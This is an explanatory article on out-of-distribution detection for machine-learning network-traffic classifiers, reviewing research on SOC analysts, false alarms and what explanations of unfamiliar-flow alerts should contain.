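# Explaining out-of-distribution network flows to security analysts

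## Network flows, classifiers and unfamiliar traffic

Network traffic classification means identifying the kind of activity that produced a stretch of network traffic, such as a video call, a software update or someone guessing passwords. Machine-learning models now do much of this work, using statistics about the traffic because they mostly cannot read its content. These models are trained to recognize a fixed list of applications and attacks, but real networks keep producing traffic that belongs to none of them. Engineers therefore sometimes add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how unfamiliar each piece of traffic is and flags it when the score passes a threshold. The flag goes to a security analyst, who needs some idea of what is odd about the traffic, why it might have happened and what to check, but the score alone provides none of this.

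### From packets to a flow record

Computers send data in packets, each with a header (where it comes from and where it is going) and a payload (the content). A large network moves millions of packets a second, far too many to study one by one, so monitoring tools group them into flows. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during a certain time interval and share common properties. The usual properties are five header values, known as the 5-tuple: source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. A port is a number that identifies which program on the receiving computer should get the packet, and encrypted web traffic conventionally goes to port 443. The five values pick out only one direction of a conversation, since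 a reply has its source and destination swapped. Flow meters that feed machine-learning models often join the two directions into one record, because the balance between them helps distinguish kinds of traffic, such as video streaming, which is mostly one-way, and peer-to-peer traffic, which is roughly even.

*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) describes how a flow meter builds the record. The meter captures a packet, timestamps it and looks up its five values in a table in memory. If the table already has an entry for those values, the meter updates the entry's counters; otherwise, it creates a new entry. It keeps only these running totals, while the packets continue through the network. On very fast links, the meter may examine only one packet in every N.

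The meter also has to decide when a flow is over. A TCP connection normally ends with an explicit closing signal, and the meter can close the record there. Otherwise it relies on timeouts. An idle timeout closes a record after a silence, typically 15 to 30 seconds on high-throughput networks and 60 to 120 seconds on quieter ones. An active timeout closes a record after a maximum duration, usually 5 to 30 minutes, even if packets are still arriving. An engineer chooses these timeouts. A short idle timeout splits a session with pauses into several records, while a long one can merge separate sessions that reuse the same addresses, ports and protocol.

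The finished record holds roughly four kinds of features. Packet sizes distinguish bulk transfers, which fill their packets, from remote typing, which sends small ones. Timing features describe the gaps between packets and are noisier because congestion anywhere along the path alters them. Volume features count bytes, packets and seconds. Protocol features include the port range and the flags that open and close a TCP connection. In *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, Corsini and Yang (2023) reduced more than 80 features to 20, including packet counts and maximum packet size in each direction, duration, packets per second, the mean and spread of the gaps between packets, and average idle time. They removed the IP addresses, so the classifier's input does not identify the server at the other end.

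Operators first identified applications by port number. As more applications moved onto the web's own ports, operators turned to deep packet inspection, which searches payloads for telltale patterns. Encryption has since made most of that inspection impossible. The share of page visits in Chrome that use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, had reached 95 to 99% by 2020 and then levelled off, according to Google figures in Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*. Encrypted connections have usually still opened with the website's name in readable form, but *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) standardises a way to hide that as well. The server's address stays visible, though one address may host many sites. Sizes, counts and timings survive encryption better, so much classification now relies on them. They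 are not a complete substitute, because, as Pekár and colleagues point out, applications are converging on the same few modern protocols and their flows look more alike as a result.

### Why a classifier always picks a known class

A flow classifier learns from labelled flow records. People can label these records by inspecting readable packets, generating traffic from known sources in a laboratory, or matching addresses against lists of known malicious servers. Training software adjusts the model's parameters so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and engineers test the model on records they held back from training. The trained classifier is a function *f* from *X*, the space of possible feature values, to *Y*, a finite set of labels.

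A neural network classifier can choose only from the finite set of classes it knows. It computes one raw score *z* for each class and returns the class with the largest score. To express confidence, it usually converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula, in which the probability of class *j* is exp(*z_j*) divided by the sum of exp(*z_k*) over all the known classes *k*. Suppose the scores for web browsing, video and file transfer are 5, 1 and 0. Web browsing then gets a probability of 97.6%. If the scores are −5, −9 and −10, it still gets 97.6%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The probabilities of the known classes must add up to one, so no probability is left for "none of these". A decision tree has the same limitation because every record ends up at a leaf, and every leaf carries a known label.

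Adding a class named "other" is of limited help. The model learns that class from whatever miscellaneous traffic the engineers collected, which doesn't include applications released later. Even when the label is correct, it doesn't identify the traffic, as *TAO-Net* (2025) notes.

The design relies on the closed-world assumption that the data a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe how models built on this assumption can assign examples of unknown classes to known ones with high confidence. Good test results do not rule out such errors. The networks that Corsini and Yang trained all scored above 99% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but they were tested on held-back traffic of the same kinds as their training data.

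### What out of distribution means

Here a flow is out of distribution (OOD) if it differs markedly from the classifier's training data, for whatever reason. This definition is broader than the one used in most machine-learning research. Yang and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, where an input belongs to a class absent from training, from covariate shift, where the inputs change but the set of classes does not. They find that most OOD research tries to detect only semantic shift and expects a good model to cope with covariate shift. That narrower definition fits network security badly. Corsini and Yang argue that traffic shifts more often in its features than in its labels. For example, when an attacker alters an attack to avoid detection, its features change but it is still an attack. An analyst can get a warning about either kind of shift and will not know in advance which it is.

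Out-of-distribution data is easy to confuse with anomalies and with open-set recognition. An anomaly is a departure from some definition of normal. A flooding attack is anomalous in any office, but it is in distribution if the training data contained plenty of floods. Traffic from the new payroll program is out of distribution even though everyone in the building considers it normal. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying known classes while also rejecting unknown ones. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) illustrates it with website fingerprinting, where a classifier learns the traffic patterns of particular sites and must detect when a visit is to some other site.

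Drift is a change over time in the traffic, or in the relation between traffic and labels. A single strange flow in otherwise ordinary traffic isn't drift. Drift can also make a classifier less accurate without any single flow looking especially strange, and it can happen quickly. Pekár and colleagues cite a model whose accuracy fell by 10% in a week.

The most harmful mistake is to assume that an out-of-distribution flow is an attack. Being out of distribution means that a flow differs from the training data, which doesn't indicate whether anyone intended harm. Many unfamiliar flows are harmless, and some attacks resemble familiar traffic. Corsini and Yang excluded infiltration attacks from their evaluation because neither their classifier nor their OOD detectors identified them well. On the available features, these attacks looked too much like other traffic.

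### Where unfamiliar flows come from

The most obvious source of unfamiliar traffic is a new application, such as a video-call service launched after the training data were collected. Updates to existing software can also change traffic, sometimes very quickly. In September 2025, Apple released iOS 26, which made its devices offer a new kind of key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. Cloudflare (2025), which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, saw the proportion of requests from iOS devices with this support rise from just under 2% to 11% in four days. The new keys are larger and increase the size of a connection's opening packets, so the traffic no longer matches what a classifier learned from the old sizes, even though people are using their phones exactly as before.

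Known traffic can look new when it comes from a different network. Corsini and Yang trained classifiers on attacks from a 2018 dataset and tested them on a similar 2017 dataset, recorded on a smaller network. Both datasets included Hulk, a tool that overwhelms web servers with requests. A combination of three OOD detectors flagged 89.8% of the 2017 Hulk flows as unfamiliar, even though the classifier had trained on Hulk. The combination also flagged up to about 18% of benign traffic, but this tendency to over-flag explains only a small part of the Hulk result.

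Measurement faults can also produce a wrong record of normal traffic. If a meter starts sampling one packet in N, it records longer gaps between packets and misses some short flows entirely. Network cards can merge several incoming packets into one of up to about 64 kilobytes before they reach the meter, which distorts the packet-size statistics. Pekár and colleagues give the example of packets 100 microseconds apart, which a clock with millisecond resolution records as simultaneous.

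Hostile traffic varies in how unfamiliar it is to the classifier. A detector may miss a wholly new attack. In one of Corsini and Yang's tests, botnet traffic (from hijacked computers under remote control) was absent from training, and a detector that relied on the classifier's own confidence flagged 0.0% of it. A variant of a known attack can be easier to detect. After training on password guessing against FTP, a file-transfer protocol, a detector that measured distance from known flows flagged all password guessing against SSH, a remote-login protocol, while the confidence-based detector flagged half. An attacker can also craft traffic to mislead the classifier, for example by padding packets and spacing them out so that the flow's statistics match those of a benign application. If they match closely enough, the flow is no longer out of distribution and the detector won't flag it.

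An OOD verdict does not distinguish between causes of unfamiliar traffic. *NetMamba+* (2026) tests unknown applications, attacks, virtual private networks and malware against one body of known traffic, using a rule that returns 0 or 1 for each flow. A harmless new application and a piece of malware both come out as 1, although they call for quite different action. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) observes that even within a single type of shift, the right response may be to clean up the input, discard it or retrain the model. On a network, other possible responses are to repair the flow meter or disconnect the computer.

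### One flow, four causes

In an invented example, an office computer sends 1.2 GB to an unfamiliar server on port 443 over one hour and receives 14 MB back. That is about 86 bytes out for every byte in, at an average upload rate of 2.7 megabits per second. The payload is encrypted. The classifier gives the flow the nearest label it has, and the OOD detector flags the flow.

An unfamiliar flow may be the first full copy made by the IT department's new backup client, an employee's upload of a long video, or data theft. It may also appear when nothing unusual happened on the computer, because the meter merged several ordinary sessions into one record after an engineer changed its timeouts.

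That last possibility would probably get less attention than it deserves. A meter with a 30-minute active timeout splits an hour of continuous traffic into at least two records, and one with a 5-minute timeout splits it into about twelve of 100 MB each. A single one-hour record can exist only if the active timeout is an hour or more. The causes can also overlap. If the training data came from a meter with a 30-minute active timeout, no training record lasted longer than that, and the duration alone would make this flow unfamiliar even if the backup client were the real cause. Merging separate sessions also requires an idle timeout long enough to bridge the gaps between them. Such merging is most plausible over UDP, a transport protocol that has no closing signal and carries some newer web traffic.

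A security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's networks and investigates alerts, decides what to do about such a flow. Its analysts begin with triage, deciding whether to close, investigate or escalate the alert. They compare the flow with other records, and a mistake in either direction is serious, since the response may be to block traffic or cut off someone's machine. For a known attack, the alert can include supporting detail. Pekár and colleagues imagine an alert that names the Mirai botnet and lists the control traffic, small packets and suspicious server names behind that conclusion. An unfamiliar flow has no named class to supply such a list, so an explanation has to come from somewhere else. Feature attribution scores each feature's contribution to the output; SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods, and here they might put most of the weight on bytes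 sent and duration. A contrast with a reference compares the flow with particular known traffic, for instance by reporting that this computer normally sends under 50 MB an hour to any outside server (the figure is invented, like the flow). An explanation by similar examples retrieves the known flows that most resemble this one. If those are last month's backups, the analyst has a lead, but a thief who copied the files to a cloud storage service might well produce a flow with the same neighbours.

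## Whether missing explanations keep classifiers out of production

Researchers often blame the slow uptake of machine learning in network security on the difficulty of knowing why a model gave a particular answer. In *Bootstrapping Trust in ML4Nets Solutions with Hybrid Explainability*, Elfandi, Sagalyn and colleagues call this a major impediment to winning network operators' trust and think it explains their general reluctance to deploy such models. However, they did not survey operators; their experiment measures how accurately decision trees can label network delays as congestion. If they are right, explaining OOD verdicts would remove the main obstacle to using an OOD detector. But most of the evidence from analysts who handle alerts suggests that large numbers of alerts about harmless activity put them off a tool sooner than a missing explanation does. Explanations matter more once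 a tool is in use, and even then their value depends a good deal on who receives them.

### The semantic gap

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators hardly used machine-learning anomaly detectors after years of academic work on them. Part of their answer was what they called the semantic gap. A detector flags activity that differs from what it learned as normal, but the operator needs to know what the activity means for the network, such as whether it is an attack, a fault or something odd that the site allows. A report may therefore be correct by the detector's definition of normal and still be useless. Some of the missing meaning depends on the site's own rules. The same file-sharing traffic might be routine at a university and forbidden at a bank, and no statistic in the flow record would distinguish them.

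The gap is wider for an OOD verdict because the classifier's training data may come from another network and another year. A flow it flags may therefore be ordinary at the analyst's site, whereas an alert from an anomaly detector trained on that site's own traffic at least means that the activity is unusual there.

Sommer and Paxson also listed four other difficulties: errors have serious consequences, training data are scarce, network traffic varies enormously, and researchers struggle to evaluate detectors soundly. Explanations solve none of these, so how much they could raise adoption depends on how much of the low adoption each difficulty accounts for.

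### Where an unexplained verdict costs time

Suppose an analyst receives an alert for the office computer's 1.2 GB upload, with only the addresses and ports, the classifier's label and an OOD score. Many SOCs keep playbooks, which set out what to do for each type of alarm, but these have no obvious entry for "unfamiliar" because it is not a type of activity. Following the playbook for the classifier's label could be worse than having no playbook, because the OOD verdict means the label may be wrong.

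The analyst then has to work out what is unusual about the flow. It could be the volume, the duration, the ratio of bytes sent to bytes received, or a timing statistic that nobody would notice by eye. The detector compared the flow with training data that the analyst normally cannot see. The analyst compares it with the computer's own history, using a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects an organisation's logs and alerts in one place. If the computer has uploaded a gigabyte every Friday since spring, the flow looks ordinary and the verdict looks like a mistake. The detector and the analyst may both be right, because they made different comparisons.

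Finding out why the flow happened takes local knowledge. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) gives several examples from SOC staff. At one SOC, analysts saw a surge of ICMP traffic, the messages that devices use to test and report on connections. The networking team sat next to them and didn't know what it was. It came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about. In another case, staff spent time investigating heavy outgoing traffic from a customer to another company before they learned that the customer had recently bought that company. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites a simulation by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez in which knowledge of the specific network improved decisions more than general expertise did.

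The analyst can't read the encrypted upload, so they may check the computer's logs or call the employee before deciding whether to close the alert. A feature attribution would mainly save the time spent working out what is unusual, but it wouldn't show that the IT department installed a backup client on Monday. If the analyst spends most of their time looking for causes like this, even a perfect explanation of the detector's calculations will save little of it.

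Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, tested how much analysts understand about an alarm by the time they judge it. They gave 12 full-time analysts at one European SOC six cases from that SOC's alarms, covering more than 30,000 logged events. The cases included a scheduled vulnerability scan and a Wi-Fi client on an unstable network. For each case, the analysts judged whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why. The analysts were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain the alarms correctly.

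The researchers chose the six cases to vary in difficulty, so a different six would have produced different percentages, but the gap between the two figures is large. Analysts can evidently handle an alarm correctly without knowing what caused it, so a missing explanation does not stop their work. The danger is that an analyst who closes a harmless alarm for the wrong reason will apply the same reason to a similar-looking one that may not be harmless.

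### What practitioners complain about

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their monitoring tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. One interviewee put the share of false alarms at 99%. After further questioning, the researchers attributed most of these to what another interviewee called benign triggers, where a rule matches what it should but the activity has a legitimate business reason. A common example is an alarm that correctly identifies an outdated version of Java the company already knows it has. Other alarms come from crude rules. One customer sells a product called a drop table, and each sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack on databases that can involve the same two words.

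The distinction may explain an apparent contradiction in the research. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that SOC staff did not regard false positives as a significant problem. People who use that term only for alerts caused by a faulty tool can hold this view and still have far too many alerts. A correct OOD verdict on a harmless new payroll program would also be a benign trigger, since the detector has worked as intended and the analyst has still lost time.

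*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, uses logs to measure the size of the problem, which interviews cannot do. It analyses 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, recorded between April 2018 and July 2022. The centre's nine-member SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 of these alerts a day. Benign triggers made up 49% of them and failed attack attempts at least 27%, while only 0.01% had any connection with a successful attack. Even at the lower daily figure, nine people reading alerts for eight hours would have about 11 seconds for each one. The alerts came from rules applied to network traffic, not from a machine-learning model, so a SOC can be overloaded before it installs a classifier.

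Unexplained alarms bothered the people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed, but their complaints were mostly about commercial intrusion detection systems whose rules are trade secrets and whose alarms may come with a one-sentence description. One incident responder had little respect for a product that didn't disclose why it raised an alarm. Still, 90% of the survey respondents used an intrusion detection system. Evidently, analysts resent unexplained alarms and trust them less, but SOCs still buy the products.

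Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools. The researchers asked interviewees why adoption was low and recorded four reasons: doubts about commercial products, the lack of any body to accredit models for government networks, a shortage of historical training data, and false alarms. One lead analyst pointed out that people do not do the same thing every day, so a model that learns what is normal will keep raising alarms. A lack of explanations is not among the four reasons, though the researchers later discuss it as a weakness of machine-learning tools.

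For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners in 2021 and 2022 and asked them directly about explanations. Fourteen had used or designed machine-learning tools. Ten named effectiveness as a factor in choosing a tool, and ten named usability, which includes being able to understand the output. Although the counts are equal, the consequences participants described suggest that effectiveness matters more. They expected customers to throw out a tool with too many false positives but to put up with one that missed some attacks, since other tools might catch those attacks.

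Thirteen of the 18 thought machine-learning tools had poor usability. One manager compared them to "a check engine light", which shows that something is wrong but not what. Rules were not always much better. The same manager described people hunting for whoever wrote a rule to ask what its alarm meant.

The researchers also described four kinds of explanation to the participants: the most important features, a confidence score, similar known examples and relevant history. Between 14 and 16 of the 18 participants thought each kind would help, while two thought none would be enough. Ten wanted explanations so they could check whether the model was correct, and nine wanted them so they could understand the event. No one thought a confidence score would help them understand the event, and one participant, a researcher, said that a score of 72% would make security people nervous. Others worried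 that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

These answers show that people like the idea of explanations. But only two participants were security analysts, while seven were managers, and it is easy to approve of an example in an interview. People might respond quite differently to an explanation during a shift.

### The explanations that incident handlers rarely opened

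Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the US had better evidence on that point because they recorded what people did. For *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, presented in 2022, they added an explanation tool to the systems of a working team of 11 analysts who took turns handling incidents. The classifier worked on files instead of network flows. It labelled PDFs and macros (small programs inside office documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain, and the analysts decided whether each alert needed further action. The tool used TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, to show the ten features that most influenced the classifier's output. Red bars marked features that pointed towards malicious, and green bars marked those that pointed towards benign.

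The researchers logged clicks for 36 days before they introduced the tool and 43 days after. They expected analysts to seek out explanations more often and the time they took to make decisions to change. The classifier raised 2,834 alerts, of which the analysts promoted 17 to "events" for deeper investigation. Analysts opened an older explanation display for two of the nine events before the change, and the new one for two of the eight events after it. Among events with an opened explanation, the average time to closure rose from 85 to 724 minutes, but a single event that stayed open for about a day accounts for the rise. The researchers also sent all 11 analysts a questionnaire about trust and satisfaction and received one reply.

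There are too few events to tell whether the new tool was better or worse than the old display. The comparison also leaves out the 2,817 alerts that were never promoted, and an explanation could well be most useful for closing one of those quickly. The low use in both periods is more informative. The analysts agreed with the classifier in 15 of the 16 events where it gave a definite answer, and nobody opened the explanation in the one disagreement. They did open it for the only event the classifier labelled "uncertain". One event is very little evidence, but people might reasonably look for reasons when a model gives them no answer, and an OOD verdict leaves an analyst in much the same position.

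Some of the causes were mundane. The tool sat in a collapsible menu in the file-scanning program, but analysts worked mainly in a separate incident-tracking system that already displayed the classifier's verdict. Some analysts missed the single day of training. Feature names such as "pdf text keyword view" meant little to anyone who had not built the model, and the tool did not show which part of the PDF had produced a feature's value.

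The researchers also conclude that they were wrong to assume that understanding the model's reasoning would help with triage. The analysts had the file itself and several detection systems that often contradicted one another, so working out why one system had fired was not an efficient way to reach a decision. Analysts might leave the menu unopened because the explanation was poorly placed or because it was irrelevant, and this deployment cannot separate the two causes. A trial with the explanation inside the main dashboard could help distinguish them.

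The three people who maintained the classifier were more interested in explanations when the researchers interviewed them. Part of their job is to look for wrong predictions, establish the correct label and decide whether to add the case to the training data. They wanted a confidence score, the total evidence for and against a label beyond the top ten features, definitions of those features, and similar files for comparison. For an OOD detector, the equivalent staff would decide whether to retrain the classifier on a new application, and a list of unusual features seems better suited to that decision than to triage.

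Nyre-Yu and colleagues also noticed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If maintainers use those decisions as training labels, they may label some of the model's mistakes as correct.

### Weighing the rival accounts

False alarms are the best-supported reason for low adoption, and a rough calculation strengthens the case. Suppose, with invented figures, that an OOD detector flags 1,000 flows a day and each takes ten minutes to check, for a total of 167 hours. Even if excellent explanations halved that time, the remaining 83 hours would be more than ten people could do in a working day. A detector that flagged 20 flows a day would need a little over three hours of checking with no explanations. Explanations become valuable once there are few enough alerts for analysts to read.

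An OOD detector is at particular risk here because it flags anything unlike its training data, which is a very general characteristic. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules that match general characteristics to cover more attacks significantly increase analysts' workload. The problem may be solvable, though. Roelofs et al. (2024) combined weak signals from many alerts in a company with more than 50,000 employees, and their model found all 592 attacks with two false positives. The evaluation used a real organisation's alerts, which is much better than using a benchmark, but it does not show how the model would perform over years of use.

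SOCs prefer rules to models because rules are quicker to fix. An engineer can quickly add a clause to a rule, whereas correcting a model usually means collecting examples of the problem and retraining it. Unstable performance is a real concern, as the classifier that lost 10% of its accuracy in a week illustrates, but it does not explain the preference, since rules also go out of date. A manager interviewed by Mink and colleagues estimated that even a good rule lasts 30 to 90 days, and a model perhaps 90 days to six months.

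Integration also takes a lot of work. Another manager in the same study said that it took a couple of years to build the data collection systems. A developer had allowed 30 days to record normal behaviour for an anomaly detector, more than the team thought necessary, and still found the baseline hard to get right. Few people know both security and machine learning well enough to adapt a model to a particular network. A SOC with no classifier faces the most work. Adding an OOD detector to a classifier that is already running should take much less, because the SOC already has the flow records.

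The fear of false alarms is harder to dispel when tools haven't been tested enough. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on using AI to filter, rank and connect alerts. Only a small share of the 87 core studies had evidence from production or the field, and most of the rest relied on public benchmarks, simulations or limited data. A buyer who sees only benchmark results cannot tell how many alerts the tool will raise on their own network. Accreditation might help with this, and some government SOCs won't install a model without it.

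One developer's testimony still directly supports Elfandi and colleagues' view that missing explanations keep classifiers out of production. The developer told Mink and colleagues that statistical products are less common than rule-based ones because people cannot explain them when something goes wrong. This is plausible because a team that cannot see why a model raised a false alarm will struggle to prevent similar ones. Explanations may therefore affect adoption indirectly, more by helping maintainers reduce false alarms than by persuading analysts to trust individual verdicts. Settling the question would require offering SOCs two tools with the same false-alarm rate, only one of which explained its output. The interviews, the NCSA logs and the Sandia deployment do not include that comparison.

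### What SOCs run, and what happens to unfamiliar flows

Classifiers are more common in production than the debate implies. Ten of the 18 people in Mink and colleagues' study used machine learning and rules together, and one said that rules handled over 90% of detection and models handled the rest. Alahmadi and colleagues' survey of 20 people found just two users of machine learning. Recruitment probably explains part of the difference. Mink and colleagues sought people with experience of security classification tools, including developers, while Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed staff inside SOCs, some of which had government customers and slow procurement.

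The NCSA's detection rules raise an alert when traffic matches a known pattern, so a flow that is merely unlike anything seen before passes without one. Parts of the network are open to researchers elsewhere, and legitimate connections can come from anywhere in the world. Since 2020 a system has handled some of the alerts automatically, for instance by blocking the addresses involved. According to Yang and colleagues, network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period they studied. An OOD detector might also have missed those four, because some attacks leave little trace in network traffic. Yang and colleagues also found that rare patterns among the alerts could help to separate successful attacks from the rest. This approach looks for unfamiliar alerts instead of unfamiliar flows.

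Elsewhere, staff learn about unfamiliar behaviour largely by asking. When a customer's server suddenly goes quiet, one SOC in Alahmadi and colleagues' study asks the customer whether anything has changed, and sometimes the customer has to go and check.

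## What a usable explanation would say

An explanation helps with triage only if it gives the analyst a reason to close, investigate or escalate the alert. A feature's weight seldom does, because "bytes sent" could contribute most to the OOD score of both a backup, which the analyst should close, and a data theft, which the analyst should escalate.

### Working back from the triage decision

Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, worked with three senior analysts to list what a junior analyst should check before making this decision. The list has 13 steps in four stages. The analyst first considers the detection rule that fired, including how specific and how old it is. The analyst then looks at the alert's history and any other alerts around the same time. In the third stage, the analyst compares the traffic with what its protocol would normally produce, and considers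 what the computer is for and whether its behaviour has changed. In the last stage, the analyst searches for evidence of an attack, which includes ruling out harmless sources such as backups and software updates.

Ten junior analysts then judged a mix of real alerts and alerts from simulated attacks. The five who followed the steps were right 92% of the time, and the other five 82%. The whole difference came from alerts that deserved escalation, which the first group judged correctly 89% of the time and the second group 66%. The first group had also received extra training in the process, which may explain some of the gain.

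The first stage is empty for an OOD verdict because no rule fired. The other stages still apply, but analysts often skip parts of them. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues listened to five junior analysts think aloud through 400 investigations. The analysts considered context, such as logs, in 97% of the investigations but related alerts in only 48%, and they looked up how often an alert had fired before just once. They often relied on memory instead. Memory is little help with traffic that is new to the network, so an explanation should supply the history.

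Okada, Oba and Yanai interviewed 15 practitioners about what makes a good written report on an alert (*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, 2026). One complained that reports list the IP addresses involved and leave the reader to find out what those systems do. Another wanted to know "what has changed compared to the past". Others asked for the writer's assumptions and clearly prioritized next actions.

An explanation that met these needs would contain six things:

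1. What is unusual, in units that analysts use. "1.2 GB sent in an hour" is clear, while a standardised value of 4.7 for "TotLen Fwd Pkts" is not.
2. What the flow is unusual compared with, such as the training data, the computer's own past or the other computers in the office.
3. Which causes fit the evidence and which do not.
4. How certain each statement is. A byte count is a measurement, but a cause is an inference.
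5. Whether other flows share the pattern.
6. What check would separate the remaining causes.

This list leaves out a clear conclusion about whether the alert is genuine, which Okada and colleagues' interviewees particularly wanted. An analyst writes a report after investigating, but an explanation of an OOD verdict comes before the investigation, when a confident conclusion would usually be a guess. The explanation can still state what nobody has examined yet.

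### Why "none of these" needs a chosen reference

The second item is harder to supply for an OOD verdict than for a class label. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that people usually want to know why something happened instead of something else. Miller calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil, and whether an answer is good depends on the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since heat is a reason to do either.

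A class label can be explained by contrast with the other classes, which serve as foils. If a classifier labels a flow as video, the analyst can ask why it didn't choose file transfer. The model learned from examples of both and has a score for each, so the explanation can focus on the features that separate them. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives the example of explaining why a bird is not a magpie. The bird's lack of white colouring might explain this, but its beak and feathers don't, because magpies have those too.

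An OOD detector adds an outcome that has no training examples. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) treats the combined system as a new classifier that returns either a known label or a rejection symbol. Unlike with the known labels, the model has not learned what flows given the rejection symbol have in common, and they may have nothing in common. Miller's paper includes an imaginary dialogue in which a user asks a program that classifies spiders and insects why it did not call an image an octopus. The program can only reply that it classifies arthropods. Similarly, a flow classifier with no class for backup clients cannot explain why it did not identify a flow as coming from one.

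Using all the known classes together as the foil, and so asking why the flow is none of them, would call for too much explanation. Miller reports the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that answering "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to giving every cause of P, which is far more than anyone wants. A flow may differ from web browsing in volume, from video in direction and from known file transfers only in duration. Listing all these differences would make it hard to see which one mattered.

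Another possible foil is the same flow, changed just enough for the system to accept it. *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) proposes explaining rejections this way. For the office computer's upload, the explanation might be that the detector would have accepted the flow at 700 MB. This correctly locates the threshold, and a maintainer might use it to adjust the detector, but an analyst would learn little from it because sending 700 MB to an unfamiliar server could be just as worrying.

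The designer or the analyst therefore has to choose a reference, and the choice can change the explanation substantially. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, give the example of a hiring model that recommends every man and nobody else. For the same male applicant, being male contributes 0.10 if the reference is the actual applicants, 90% of whom are men, and 0.50 if the reference gives men and women equal weight.

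Many attribution methods compare an output with the model's average output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no real case with that output. Even if there is one, it may be a poor comparison. Lipton held that a fact and its foil need largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. A 1.2 GB upload differs from a typical short web request in almost every respect, so listing the differences doesn't help an analyst. Comparing it with the largest known uploads would be more informative.

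Two kinds of contrast that Miller describes fit triage especially well. One compares the same object at two times, as in "Why did this computer send 1.2 GB today when it sent under 50 MB an hour last month?" The other compares two objects, as in "Why did this computer send so much when the one on the next desk did not?" Both use references that an analyst can look up. But neither explains why the detector flagged the flow if the detector used only the training data. An explanation should therefore separate claims about the detector, such as "The detector flagged this because no training flow was so large", from claims about the network, such as "This computer has never done this before".

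### Criteria for explaining traffic classifiers

*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to setting a standard for such explanations. It proposes that experts check whether a traffic classifier has learned meaningful patterns, and it adapts eight criteria for judging the explanations they would use. The criteria were not meant for OOD verdicts, and most need some adjustment.

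| Criterion | What it requires for a traffic classifier | What changes for an OOD verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation describes the model's actual reasoning | It must describe the detector's calculation, which may differ from the classifier's |
| Consistency | Identical traffic gets identical explanations | Identical flows from two computers need different explanations if the reference is each computer's past |
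| Continuity | Similar flows get similar explanations | Of two nearly identical flows on either side of the threshold, only one gets an explanation |
| Compactness | Only the most relevant features appear | Leaving out a minor feature is usually safe, but leaving out a possible cause may not be |
| Composition | The layout is clear and suits the type of explanation | Little changes |
| Context | The content suits the expert's goals and knowledge | The goal is to decide about one flow instead of judging a model |
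| Coherence | The explanation agrees with networking knowledge | New traffic can surprise an expert, so a surprising explanation may be right |
| Controllability | The expert can compare subsets and try other scenarios | The analyst also needs to be able to change the reference |

Cherepanov and colleagues took the eight from a set of twelve in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations. They kept the content criteria that test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, a reasonable choice for people validating a classifier. The four they left out matter a great deal here. Contrastivity is whether an explanation answers "why not?" questions, which requires a reference. Covariate complexity is whether people can understand the features, which depends partly on the choice of units. Confidence is whether the explanation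 states certainty, and completeness is how much of the model's behaviour it covers.

An explanation could meet all twelve criteria without mentioning possible causes, similar flows or the next check. "Context" could be stretched to include them, since it covers whatever is relevant to the user, but such a broad criterion wouldn't help a designer decide what to include. The criteria mostly concern how well an explanation describes a model and how easily a person can use the explanation, but an analyst also needs to know about the network.

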